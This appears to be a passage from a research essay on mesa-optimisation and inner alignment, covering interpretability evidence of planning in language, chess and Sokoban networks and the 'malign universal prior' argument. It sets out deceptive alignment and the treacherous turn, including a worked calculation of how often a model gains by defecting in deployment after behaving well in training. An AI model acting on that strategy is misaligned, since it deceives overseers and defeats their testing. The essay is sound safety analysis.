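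The paper treats unintended optimisation and inner alignment as separate problems because a system can have either one alone. For example, a company might train a system to increase the sales its website records, expecting to get a set of rules for placing advertisements, but instead get a planner that aims to increase recorded sales. The planner has no inner alignment problem, since its objective matches the base objective, but it may enter fake orders, which the expected rules could not have done. In the reverse case, engineers want a planner and get one, but it heads for red things instead of doors.

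The fake orders also show a failure of outer alignment, the match between the base objective and what the designers want. When that match is poor, aligning the planner with the base objective may be worse than having no planner. Preventing mesa-optimisers would also remove the inner alignment problem, but Hubinger and colleagues thought the conditions that produce them were "very poorly understood".

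### The treacherous turn

The worst case is a mesa-optimiser that has learned what the base objective is without adopting it. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and in its most extreme form it leads to Bostrom's treacherous turn. Deceptive alignment requires three conditions. The mesa-optimiser's objective must extend beyond the next update of its weights, since otherwise the update would not affect whether that objective is achieved. The mesa-optimiser must be able to model that training selects for a particular objective, and have some idea of what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end.

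A robot on a small grid illustrates the incentive. The base objective is to reach corner A, while the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are two training episodes, followed by three in deployment. If the robot goes to B during training, the base optimiser changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A both times, it keeps its objective and can reach B in all three deployment episodes. A robot that knows these rules therefore does best by its own objective if it goes to A in both training episodes.

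The robot can gain from defecting even if it cannot tell training from deployment. If it goes to B with probability p in each episode, the expected number of visits to B is

p + (1 − p)p + 3p(1 − p)².

The expression is largest at p = 5/9 (about 0.56), where it equals 1.13 visits. Always going to B gives one visit and never going there gives none. Hubinger and colleagues give the best probability as about 0.61, a small difference that does not affect their point.

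Low average error cannot rule out a learned optimiser that behaves well in testing and defects later. A system that answers a million ordinary test requests correctly may be aligned, or it may defect only on an input that the testers never present. Testers cannot produce some such inputs, for example the factors of a very large number that nobody could factorise during training. Even if one of the million requests did trigger a defection, the average error would barely change, but a single defection by a system that controls a power grid could be a disaster.

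Further training doesn't necessarily help either. After a defection, an update might correct the objective, or it might improve the system's planning until it no longer makes detectable mistakes.

It is uncertain how likely all this is, and Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis speculative. They argue that many objectives fit the training data but few match the base objective, so if deception protects whichever objective the model has, that objective will probably differ from the base objective. The argument relies on the number of possible objectives and does not establish how likely training is to find each one. They also give a reason why deception might be less likely, which is that a deceptive model has to use computation to look for chances to defect, while an aligned model can use it on the task.

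### Planning ahead in language models

Evidence from trained networks can be relevant to three separate claims: that the network searches, that it represents an objective, and that this objective conflicts with the one it was trained on. Recent work on language models mostly concerns a weak form of the second claim.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Being able to read a future word off the network's activity is not enough, because a model's output can be predictable without a plan. For example, an observer could predict the future output of a model that only ever prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but the model would not need a plan to produce it.

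Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model must already represent "accountant". The largest model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always chose "a". They then looked for features, components of the network's activity that each respond to a single concept. When they switched off the features for the planned word, models that had chosen "an" correctly did worse. When they multiplied those features by five in cases where the models had failed, performance improved sharply. The plan therefore influenced the output, at least over a distance of one word.

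Longer plans were rarer, but Hanna and Ameisen recount one that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it had a feature for "rabbit" that controlled the rhyme. Changing such a feature altered both the last word and the words leading up to it. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports an independent replication of the finding on open models.

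Hanna and Ameisen found less planning when they gave Qwen-3 models 985 first lines to complete. The largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. When they suppressed the features for one rhyme and boosted those for another, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of each line and compared how reliably the new and original wordings led to the new rhyme. They found almost no difference. In a few couplets, the larger models seemed to prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

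These models represent a target, but the experiments do not show them comparing alternatives and choosing the best, or pursuing an objective at odds with training. The planning is unintended because nobody built in a planner, and basic language-model training scores the prediction of each next word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this training creates little pressure to plan, since it supplies the correct earlier word even when the model has failed to prepare for it. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output might create more, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. The largest model tested is small by current standards, and planning increased with size, so the results do not limit how much larger models might plan.

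### Look-ahead in a chess network

Evidence of something closer to search comes from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. Leela combines a network with a hand-written tree search, but researchers have studied the network alone as it chooses a move in a single forward pass.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, established that the chess network Leela looks ahead in some positions. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In each puzzle, they replaced Leela's activity on one square with its activity from a slightly altered board. Doing this in one layer, on the square where the player's second move would land, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For the most influential square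 with no obvious role in each puzzle, the average reduction was only 0.55. A simple classifier could also predict the player's second move from Leela's activity with 92 per cent accuracy.

Search requires considering alternatives, not just a single line of future moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. This look-ahead varied greatly from position to position.

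Leela sometimes finds the right move but does not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if its later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output did not. The look-ahead still worked in these positions. In 87.3 per cent of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. When the researchers steered the network away from its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

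Leela's network therefore shows internal look-ahead and some evidence of search, but the researchers did not find an objective by which it ranks the lines it considers. Its second output, which predicts who will win, rated the position after the correct move above the position after the chosen move in 97 per cent of the failed puzzles, but the designers built and trained that output deliberately. The failures depart from the training target, which would have put almost all its weight on the solution. However, they come from a bias towards cautious moves that suits most positions, not from a rival objective.

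It is less obvious whether anyone intended the look-ahead. Nobody wrote it into Leela's network, but the network is trained to predict which moves the hand-written search will examine most, and doing some searching itself helps it do so. Training on the results of the built-in search therefore seems to have encouraged another search inside the network, which fits poorly with Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that building in a search would reduce the need for a learned one.

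### Planning in Sokoban

The fullest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays Sokoban well without a built-in planner or model of the game. It learns from reward alone and runs its layers several times before each move.

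In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain much of how such a network forms a plan. Parts of its memory, which they call path channels, work like a map of the grid. High activity on a square in the "right" channel means a box on that square will move right. The network extends paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path meets a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the bad section. When two paths compete, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

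The network uses its plan to solve puzzles. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the network had stored in its 59 path channels, the rate of solved puzzles fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they erased 37 other channels. Because the two groups differ in size, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, and the rate still fell by 41.3 per cent.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short route or a long one, then altered its internal plan to rule out the short route. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases. In 200 similar levels that tested the route of a box, the alterations worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases. Random alterations of similar size worked in at most 34 per cent on average.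 When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, its plans improved during the wait. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that the agent sometimes gives itself extra time to compute by pacing in circles at the start of a level.

The network is searching by any reasonable standard, since it forms alternative paths, discards those that fail and picks among the rest. It arguably also represents an objective, because activity in its path channels spreads from targets and obstacles and decides between paths, much as an estimate of future reward would. But the training reward deducts 0.1 for every step, and Taufeeque and colleagues found no such penalty in the path channels. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path tends to connect first. The researchers used this to make it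 choose the longer of two paths.

The network's objective thus differs only slightly from the training objective, and Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference benign. It resembles the cleaning robots' substitute objectives because it gives nearly the right behaviour in ordinary puzzles but can go wrong in unusual ones.

Accounts of what the designers intended vary. Bush and colleagues call the network a generic agent, whereas *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* describes the Sokoban networks as "trained for planning". The second description seems more accurate. Guez and colleagues called their paper *An investigation of model-free planning*, chose a puzzle that requires planning, and gave the network time to compute before each move. As in meta-reinforcement learning, nobody wrote the inner procedure, but the researchers set up conditions in which it would be useful and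 were looking for it.

### Gradient descent inside a predictor

Earlier experiments found optimisation in networks that only predict. Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their input without any change to their weights, an ability researchers call in-context learning. In 2022 and 2023, von Oswald and colleagues proposed that a transformer can do this by internally running gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

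The idea is easiest to see in linear regression. The network receives pairs of numbers (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, followed by a new x, and has to predict the y that goes with it. Suppose it uses the rule y = wx and starts from w = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, gives w = η(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …). The prediction is then

η(x₁y₁x + x₂y₂x + …).

This is a sum of the known y values, each weighted by the product of its x and the new x. Attention, the basic operation of a transformer, can compute sums of this form. If the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η is 0.2, then w = 2, and the network predicts 6 for x = 3.

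According to *When Context Sticks* (2026), researchers first set the weights of a single attention layer by hand so that it performed one step of gradient descent, then found that ordinary training could produce the same weights. *Context Collapse* (2026) adds that the trained networks could learn more advanced procedures, which also correct for the curvature of the error. In later theoretical work, Ahn and colleagues found that the best possible weights carry out one step of a modified gradient descent, and that each further layer can add another.

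These networks run an optimisation procedure that aims for a small squared error, which matches the training objective. The objective is built into the form of the computation rather than stored separately, and the procedure doesn't search through a list of options, so it fits the narrow definition of an optimiser poorly. The researchers chose regression tasks for this purpose and knew which weights they hoped to find, so the result is weak evidence that optimisers arise unintentionally.

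Whether larger language models learn in this way is still disputed. *When Context Sticks* lists rival explanations, including that models infer their task by something like Bayesian reasoning, or that they match and copy earlier patterns. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a 2024 study of linear regression in which inputs designed to fool one transformer often failed to fool standard learning algorithms or another transformer with a different random start. If all of them ran the same gradient descent, we would expect the same inputs to fool them all.

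### Whether "optimiser" is the right word

Taufeeque and colleagues make the strongest claim to have found a mesa-optimiser. They don't count regression inside a transformer, because it involves no agent acting in the world. But they say their Sokoban network settles, "in the affirmative", whether mesa-optimisers that act as agents exist. They can point to the parts of the network that form plans and to the values used to choose between them. Describing the network as an optimiser also helps to predict its behaviour outside the training conditions. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but they got it to solve a 40-by-40 board by strengthening the connections that extend its paths.

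The best argument against calling these systems optimisers is that the word suggests one can predict a system's behaviour in new circumstances from its objective. Leela does not behave that way in the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, where the network finds the solution but prefers a more cautious move. Language models fit the description even less well. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning in Qwen-3 is piecemeal, with one mechanism for choosing "an", another for rhymes, and no general planner. A sceptic can add that all the targets in these experiments lie within a single puzzle, sentence or regression problem, while a treacherous turn needs an objective that extends beyond training.

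Hubinger and colleagues allowed for this objection. They assumed that a system that searches will pursue a coherent objective, but wrote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

The term "optimiser" fits the Sokoban network well, although a strict reader could object that the network does not explicitly represent its preference for short paths as an objective. In Leela's network, the term describes one of several processes that compete to choose the move. Calling Qwen-3 as a whole an optimiser suggests more unity than anyone has found in it.

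## Why induction is singled out

The Sokoban and chess networks choose actions, and it is hard to establish what objective, if any, guides those choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest making the problem smaller by studying restricted kinds of optimisation, with induction as their example. A restricted kind includes only optimisers that meet some extra condition, and researchers study it in the hope of proving more about them than about optimisers in general.

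### Four kinds of restriction

The restriction can apply to the task, the outputs, the hypotheses searched or the computation allowed. A weather service that rewards a system only for accurate forecasts has restricted the task. If the system can only print a chance of rain, the service has restricted its outputs. Either restriction can hold without the other. A robot rewarded only for accurate forecasts but free to move around could cover the rain gauge and forecast a dry day. A system that can only print a chance of rain, but is rewarded for umbrella sales, would do best to exaggerate that chance.

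The service could also limit the hypotheses it considers. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes context tree weighting, a method that predicts each symbol from the few before it by averaging over all prediction trees up to a fixed depth. The number of trees is enormous, but each one only looks up the recent symbols and returns a probability, so none can plan.

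Limits on computation penalise slow programs. Levin complexity, for example, adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a 100-bit program that runs for about a million steps counts as 120 bits.

Being short or fast does not make a program trustworthy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine wanting a program that only ever prints 1, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe and nobody can understand the code. Among programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, one takes the longest to do so. A tester would have to watch a program of that length for even longer to be certain it will never print a 0. This time grows with program length faster than any computable function. Insisting on fast programs does not help either, since a program can delay its 0 even further with slightly more code.

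Induction restricts the task. The inductors in this literature usually have restricted outputs too, because they return only probabilities, though people may then act on them. The universal prior leaves the hypotheses and the computation unrestricted, so every program is a candidate, however slowly it runs.

### An objective about facts

One reason to start with induction is that its objective is accuracy about facts. Designers who want a system to serve human values have to find a measurable stand-in for those values, and the system may then exploit the difference between the two. A weather forecasting system needs no stand-in, because its forecasts can be checked against the actual weather. Its designers can get the base objective right, or nearly right, and then study separately what may go wrong inside the system.

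The weakness of this reason is that a correct base objective does not determine the mesa-objective or the system's behaviour in rare but important cases, such as a flood.

### The universal prior

A further reason for choosing induction is that it has a mathematical ideal to analyse. The universal prior gives a string of bits x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all minimal programs p with U(p) = x*.

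Here U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program p is a string of bits of length ℓ(p). The condition U(p) = x* means that the program's output begins with x. A program is minimal if removing bits from its end would stop it from printing x. The sum includes only minimal programs because it would otherwise count the same program many times with useless bits attached.

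Each program's weight is the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so a 3-bit program has weight 1/8 and a 4-bit program has weight 1/16. M(x) is the probability that a program produced this way prints something beginning with x. After seeing x, the inductor predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

Rathmanner and Hutter also give a second form, which agrees with the first up to a constant factor:

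ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

Each ν is a hypothesis, and ν(x) is the probability it gives to x. K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν on the machine U, and w(ν) is the prior weight of ν. The sum includes every computable hypothesis, along with some whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. The calculation is the same as for the device that printed 1s and 0s, but with infinitely many hypotheses instead of three.

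An inductor that uses this prior is still an optimiser, and it looks for a short program that predicts well. The usual score for a prediction is its log loss, −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. Giving a fair coin toss even odds, for example, has a log loss of one bit. After the inductor has seen x, the hypothesis with the smallest total of program length and log loss has the most weight. Suppose a 20-bit hypothesis has a log loss of 30 bits on x, while a 45-bit hypothesis has predicted x perfectly. Their totals are 50 and 45, so the longer hypothesis has 2⁵, or 32, times the weight of the shorter one.

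### The error bound

The mixture ξ includes every hypothesis h multiplied by its weight, so ξ(x) can never be smaller than w(h) h(x). Taking logarithms gives

[−log₂ ξ(x)] − [−log₂ h(x)] ≤ −log₂ w(h).

The left side is the inductor's total log loss minus that of h. If h is the true hypothesis and its shortest program is 100 bits long, the inductor loses at most 100 bits more than a predictor that knew h was true from the start, however long the sequence.

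In the earlier example, the hypothesis that every bit is 1 had a prior weight of 3/8, so the bound is log₂(8/3), or about 1.42 bits. After three 1s, the inductor's total loss is log₂(16/9), about 0.83 bits, and the hypothesis's loss is zero. If the device keeps printing 1s forever, the inductor's total loss approaches the bound but never exceeds it.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) separates this result from one that needs an assumption about the source of the data. The inequality holds on every sequence and for every hypothesis in the class, whether or not the hypothesis is true. But we can use it to compare the inductor with the true source only if that source belongs to the class. In that case, the inductor's predictions also converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. For the universal prior, this means assuming that a computable source generates the data. Even then,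 the bound limits only the total loss, not how the loss is distributed across predictions.

Rathmanner and Hutter consider it a very weak assumption that the observations come from a computable source, because every physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg finds the assumption hard to evaluate. If it fails, the inductor still does nearly as well as each hypothesis in the class, but Demski and Garrabrant warn that its weights may oscillate forever and that it may estimate hidden quantities badly. The assumption is especially awkward for an embedded inductor. The ideal inductor is uncomputable, so if its predictions affect what it later observes, the source of those observations may be uncomputable too.

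### Uncomputability and the choice of machine

Nobody can run the ideal inductor, because calculating M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs eventually print x, and no general procedure can determine this. Running more programs for longer gives estimates of M(x) that rise towards the correct value. Sterkenburg points out that estimates of the predictions also converge eventually, but because each prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, further computation may make an estimate worse before making it better.

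The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that any predictor able to learn all computable sequences must itself be uncomputable. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing its forecast at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gave a probability of at most a half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor incurs a log loss of at least one bit at every step, so it never learns the sequence.

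The ideal also depends on the choice of U, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a bad enough choice can make the error bound arbitrarily large. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that, for any short string and any continuation of it, some universal machine predicts that continuation. They reply that the machine matters less as data accumulate, and suggest placing existing scientific knowledge in front of the string. Averaging over machines still requires a choice, since someone has to pick the weights, and Young proves that a weighted mixture over all universal machines is itself a Solomonoff inductor.

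Defenders of the ideal often answer the first problem by appealing to computable approximations, and the second by arguing that inductors with different machines converge in the long run. Sterkenburg cites the philosopher Sven Neth's objection that they cannot rely on both answers, because two computable approximations need not converge. He adds that any computable method counts as an approximation of the ideal for some choice of machine and computing limits, so the advice to approximate it rules out no computable method. He concludes that every computable learner needs restrictive assumptions, which suit only some circumstances.

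In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) agree that the ideal is uncomputable and that learning always needs an initial bias. Their example is an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 that takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule f(x) = x fits, but so does a cubic (with arithmetic modulo 19) that takes 0 to 9, and the data do not favour either. Instead of looking for a neutral measure of simplicity, they propose measuring a program's length relative to the information a predictor already has. They prove that another predictor can then beat the inductor only to the extent that the other predictor's code already contains information about the data.

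This makes the choice of machine less arbitrary, because it depends on the predictor's situation, but it does not remove Putnam's obstacle. Ebtekar and colleagues also see evidence that frontier AI systems roughly approximate the ideal. To answer Sterkenburg, they would need to specify a machine and a standard of approximation that some learning methods fail to meet.

These criticisms weaken Solomonoff induction more as a standard for real learners than as a test case for subsystem alignment. Demski and Garrabrant compare themselves to a theorist whose model is too slow to run but helps to explain programs that do run. They accept that an idealisation can leave out what matters, and think embedded agents face some problems that the ideal does not. A proof about the ideal is therefore weak evidence about a real predictor if the proof relies on unlimited computation or access to every computable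 hypothesis.

### Induction as part of a general agent

Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that optimal intelligence may just be optimal induction combined with optimal decision-making. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has this structure. It uses a universal prior to predict the results of its possible actions and takes the action with the highest expected reward. If a hostile hypothesis controlled the predictions, it could control the actions too, for instance by predicting disaster for every plan but one. A failure in induction would then carry over to a much wider kind of optimisation.

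Solving the problem for induction would not solve it for agents as a whole, because an agent with a perfectly benign predictor could still have the wrong goal, or a planning subsystem that works against the rest of it. The argument also assumes that the predictor is a recognisable part of the agent, as it is in AIXI. Nobody built a separate predictor into the Sokoban network, so it is less clear which part of it a theory of benign induction would apply to.

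### Safer, or simpler to study

Saying that induction is safer than other optimisation means that a system that only predicts is less likely to contain adversaries or do harm. This is different from saying that induction is a simpler place to study the same problem, which could be true even if inductors were dangerous. Demski and Garrabrant's text supports only the claim about simplicity, since it treats benign induction as an unsolved problem.

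There is some evidence that a poor choice of prior harms prediction less than action. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) observe that changing the universal machine changes the number of errors an inductor makes on a computable sequence only by a constant. They show that no comparable guarantee can hold for AIXI. For example, they construct a "dogmatic prior", under which any departure from a chosen policy very probably leads to zero reward for ever. AIXI then follows that policy unless the policy's expected reward falls close to zero, so it may never discover that the prior was wrong.

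A predictor with an equally bad prior keeps receiving observations whatever it predicts, as long as its predictions do not affect them. A false hypothesis loses weight each time it predicts worse than its rivals. This protects the predictor against hypotheses that are simply mistaken, but not against one that makes a treacherous turn.

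## The argument that simple hypotheses can contain adversaries

A hypothesis that makes a treacherous turn predicts as well as its rivals until a decision matters, so no earlier observation lowers its weight relative to theirs. The only safeguard is a low prior weight, which at first seems sufficient. A program that predicts honestly for ten years and then lies seems to need all of the honest program's code, plus some for the lie, and each extra bit halves its prior weight.

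Paul Christiano argued in "What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?" (2016) that a treacherous hypothesis can do without that code. The program may contain little more than the laws and starting state of a universe. Consequentialists, which are agents that choose actions for their effects according to their preferences, evolve in that universe. They realise that somebody elsewhere may be relying on the universal prior, and they decide for themselves when to predict honestly and when to lie. The argument has five premises:

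1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which consequentialists evolve.
2. The consequentialists can work out which parts of their universe are simplest to read out, and can control those parts.
3. Some of them will want to influence people who use the universal prior.
4. They will concentrate on important decisions made with it, and this gives their predictions extra weight there.
5. They will predict accurately until such a decision arrives, and then mislead.

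In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu expanded the argument with examples, replies to objections and rough numbers. "Malign" here means that agents inside the hypotheses steer the predictions.

Suppose a hostile program and an honest one, which simulates our physics and reads off the right sensor, have both predicted every observation so far. The inductor's next prediction then depends on their relative lengths. If the hostile program is 10 bits shorter, it has 1,024 times the weight, and the inductor gives its false prediction a probability of about 99.9 per cent. If it is 10 bits longer, that probability is about 0.1 per cent.

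### Universes in a few lines of code

Because the universal prior ignores running time, a program can encode some laws of physics and simulate billions of years under them without losing prior probability. Conway's Game of Life shows how few laws an interesting world needs. It is a grid of cells, each live or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. These rules produce patterns that move, grow and interact. Christiano expected that even Turing machines with only two to four internal states could produce rich worlds hospitable to life. Xu adds that evolution is a fairly simple regularity, so it probably appears in many universes.

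Nobody has seen intelligent life evolve in the Game of Life, so this premise extrapolates from our own universe and from much simpler patterns. It is still the easiest of the five to accept, because the prior includes every program and the argument needs only one suitable universe that is simple enough.

Xu uses an analogy to explain how the shortest way to predict something on Earth could involve simulating another universe. In a deliberately awkward version of the programming language Python, one has to type every letter of code ten times, except for text inside quotation marks. Python has a command that runs any text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost any program is to type that command the long way and give it ordinary Python in quotation marks. If the awkward language had a security feature that ordinary Python lacked, these programs would all bypass it.

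Xu then lists four ways a program could predict what a person will type next. It could simulate the person and their surroundings, the entire Earth, our universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Simulating our whole universe may take less code than simulating the Earth, because the universe had simpler initial conditions. But the program must then locate one typist in it, which could take a lot of code. The fourth way takes even less code if the other universe is simpler than ours and its inhabitants locate the typist.

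### Channels the inhabitants can control

A program that simulates a universe also needs a rule for turning it into a string of bits, such as printing the state of one cell every thousand steps. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our own universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. We could control that program's output by moving iron. The rule is too complicated to have much weight, so a civilisation would look for simpler ones. In the Game of Life, it might take control of cells that were alive at the start, since these are easier to specify than most. Weight falls so quickly with complexity that a few small regions might provide most of the available influence.

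A civilisation may be unable to control the simplest channels. A rule that reads a cell from the first moment will print a long stretch of output before any life exists, and one that reads a cell at every step may be too fast for anyone to control. Xu answers that a civilisation could deal with the speed by computing its predictions first and broadcasting them later, or by using the simplest channel that its physics allows it to control. For the timing problem, he relays Christiano's point that the honest hypothesis has the same difficulty, because it must also start reading at a particular time and place. A late starting time need not take much code, since a huge round number can be easier to specify than an ordinary date.

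Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, made a more fundamental objection in 2021. He described each hypothesis as a Turing machine with work tapes, where the computation happens, and a separate output tape that the machine can write on but never read. The inhabitants live on the work tapes, where nothing depends on what has been written to the output tape, so they can discover their physics by experiment but not the output rule. For every machine that prints a 1 in a given situation, an equally probable machine prints a 0. Cohen considered a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might print a 0, print a 1 or do nothing. This gives 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty.

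Christiano replied that the inhabitants don't need to know the rule, because the same physics occurs in many programs with different output rules. If they encode their message as photons of two frequencies, a few of the programs will read the photons correctly, some will swap the 1s and 0s, and most will print something unrelated. The inductor discards any program whose output contradicts its observations, so only those that read the photons correctly remain. Not knowing the rule therefore reduces the inhabitants' total weight but does not garble their message.

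The honest hypothesis incurs a similar complexity penalty, since a rule that reads one particular camera on Earth is also one among a vast number. Christiano supposed that a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of output rules read such a camera, while 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ read the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation could arrange. He made up both numbers to illustrate how a deliberate signal could be easier to read out than a camera that nobody designed for the purpose. A civilisation can also send the same message through many channels at once.

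This reply refutes the claim that the inhabitants can have no influence at all. Cohen later granted that they were not totally ignorant, because they could expect their machine's output to be simple relative to their world, though he thought this gave them very little to work with. The remaining question was how many bits their guesses would require.

### Why they would bother

Someone who controls a prediction may also control the decision based on it. Xu imagines people who use the prior to choose which program to write and run next. A civilisation inside a hypothesis could steer them towards a program that contains the civilisation, and so break into their universe. Other civilisations might have more generous aims, such as making more people happy.

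Christiano's argument does not require most civilisations to try this. If one in a thousand does, the hypothesis loses about 10 bits. A single civilisation could also choose at random whether to try, with a 1 per cent chance of doing so, and the hypothesis would then lose less than 7 bits. If hostile hypotheses had 1,000 times the weight of the honest one, they would have 99.9 per cent of the total. If the civilisations behind them halved their effort, the hostile hypotheses would still have 500 times its weight, or 99.8 per cent of the total, so the civilisations would give up almost no influence.

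The work might still not be worth doing, because a civilisation would have to study other universes and find out who in them uses the prior, with computing power that it could use for things it values directly. Xu thinks of this as a roughly fixed amount of effort that brings influence over many universes at once. nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, raised the related doubt that the argument needs a gap between the computing power required to use the prior and the much smaller amount required to understand it well enough to control it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem nearly always differ greatly in efficiency. That is true of ordinary problems, but no computable civilisation can run the ideal inductor, so its members would have to predict the inductor's behaviour by general reasoning,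 and nobody has shown how precise such reasoning could be.

Civilisations may also decide that there is nobody to influence. If everyone concludes that the prior is untrustworthy, nobody will use it to make decisions, so nobody will gain by manipulating it. Xu notes that this reason for restraint fails if even one civilisation has enough computing power to use a close approximation of the prior before it notices the danger. Cohen suggested that inhabitants might also hold back because they believe that they exist only as long as their output matches somebody's data, and so would see a false prediction as suicide. Christiano answered that he was imagining people reasoning about the prior without running these programs, so there would be no simulation to switch off.

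Christiano acknowledged another difficulty with that answer, which is that the inhabitants must think their choices affect the conclusions of someone who merely reasons about them. If very few agents think this way, the hostile hypotheses lose weight, and if none do, the argument fails. He told Cohen that his main uncertainty about the broader question was whether any sophisticated civilisation would be motivated to do this.

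Even if many are motivated, they will want different things, so their influences might cancel out. Xu gives two replies. First, the penalty for complexity is so steep that one simple universe may dominate any given version of the prior. Second, if 100 universes had equal weight, each could act with a probability of 1 per cent and expect a hundredth of the gains. But if the universes choose independently, exactly one acts only about 37 per cent of the time, and two or more clash about 26 per cent of the time. Xu also mentions acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate by reasoning about what the others would do.

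However, cancellation would not make the predictions good. If hostile hypotheses have most of the weight and push the prediction equally in opposite directions, the inductor makes no clear prediction about something the honest hypothesis would have predicted correctly.

### The anthropic update

No predictor can outperform the universal prior on every possible sequence, but the inhabitants can gain an advantage on the sequences they care about by sacrificing accuracy on the others. Their universe is simple according to only some universal machines, so they have a chance of influence only where someone uses one of those machines. They can also ignore any sequence that has no bearing on an important decision. This concentration on the cases that matter is called the "anthropic update", after anthropic reasoning, in which one draws conclusions from being an observer in a particular situation.

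The laws of physics apply equally to the inside of a star and a camera in a laboratory, so the honest hypothesis needs extra code to pick out the camera. The inhabitants instead look for sequences that feed into important decisions and choose one at random. With about a thousand equally attractive targets, specifying the choice takes only 10 bits, however much code it would take to describe the target from scratch.

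The argument therefore applies only to some predictions. One commenter on Xu's post pointed out that someone might use the prior to check the randomness of 64-bit strings from a random number generator, and that no alien would care about the result. Xu answered that the argument concerns decisions with large consequences, such as those over substantial resources.

### Waiting for the decision that matters

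The inhabitants gain nothing from lying early, because one badly wrong prediction removes most of their hypothesis's weight. They therefore do best to predict accurately until their target decision arrives. The inductor's error bound limits its total loss but doesn't rule out a serious mistake on that decision.

An instruction to switch would make a predictor more complicated than one that never switches. Xu answers this objection by saying that the program in his scenario contains no such instruction. Its inhabitants work out for themselves that they should predict well and then exert influence, just as a chess player makes a plan that nobody wrote into the laws of physics.

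This reply removes only the penalty for encoding the instruction. The program still has to describe the inhabitants' universe, and only some of its possible civilisations will choose this target and this lie. Because they would choose differently, each particular lie gets less weight, just as it would if the program needed extra code. The honest hypothesis has no such penalty, so the hostile one can outweigh it only by saving more bits elsewhere.

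### Xu's estimates in bits

Xu tried to estimate both the number of bits added and the number saved. The conversions to bits below use 8 bits per byte and the base-2 logarithm of each fraction.

| Quantity | Xu's figure | In bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 6 bytes | 48 | The shortest of several real programs |
| Starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 8 bytes | 64 | A guess that an 8-by-8 square is enough |
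| Sampling rule | 2 bytes | 16 | A guess |
| Total for this universe | 16 bytes | 128 | The sum of the above |
| Any universe with suitable consequentialists | 10 to 1,000 bytes | 80 to 8,000 | A guess |
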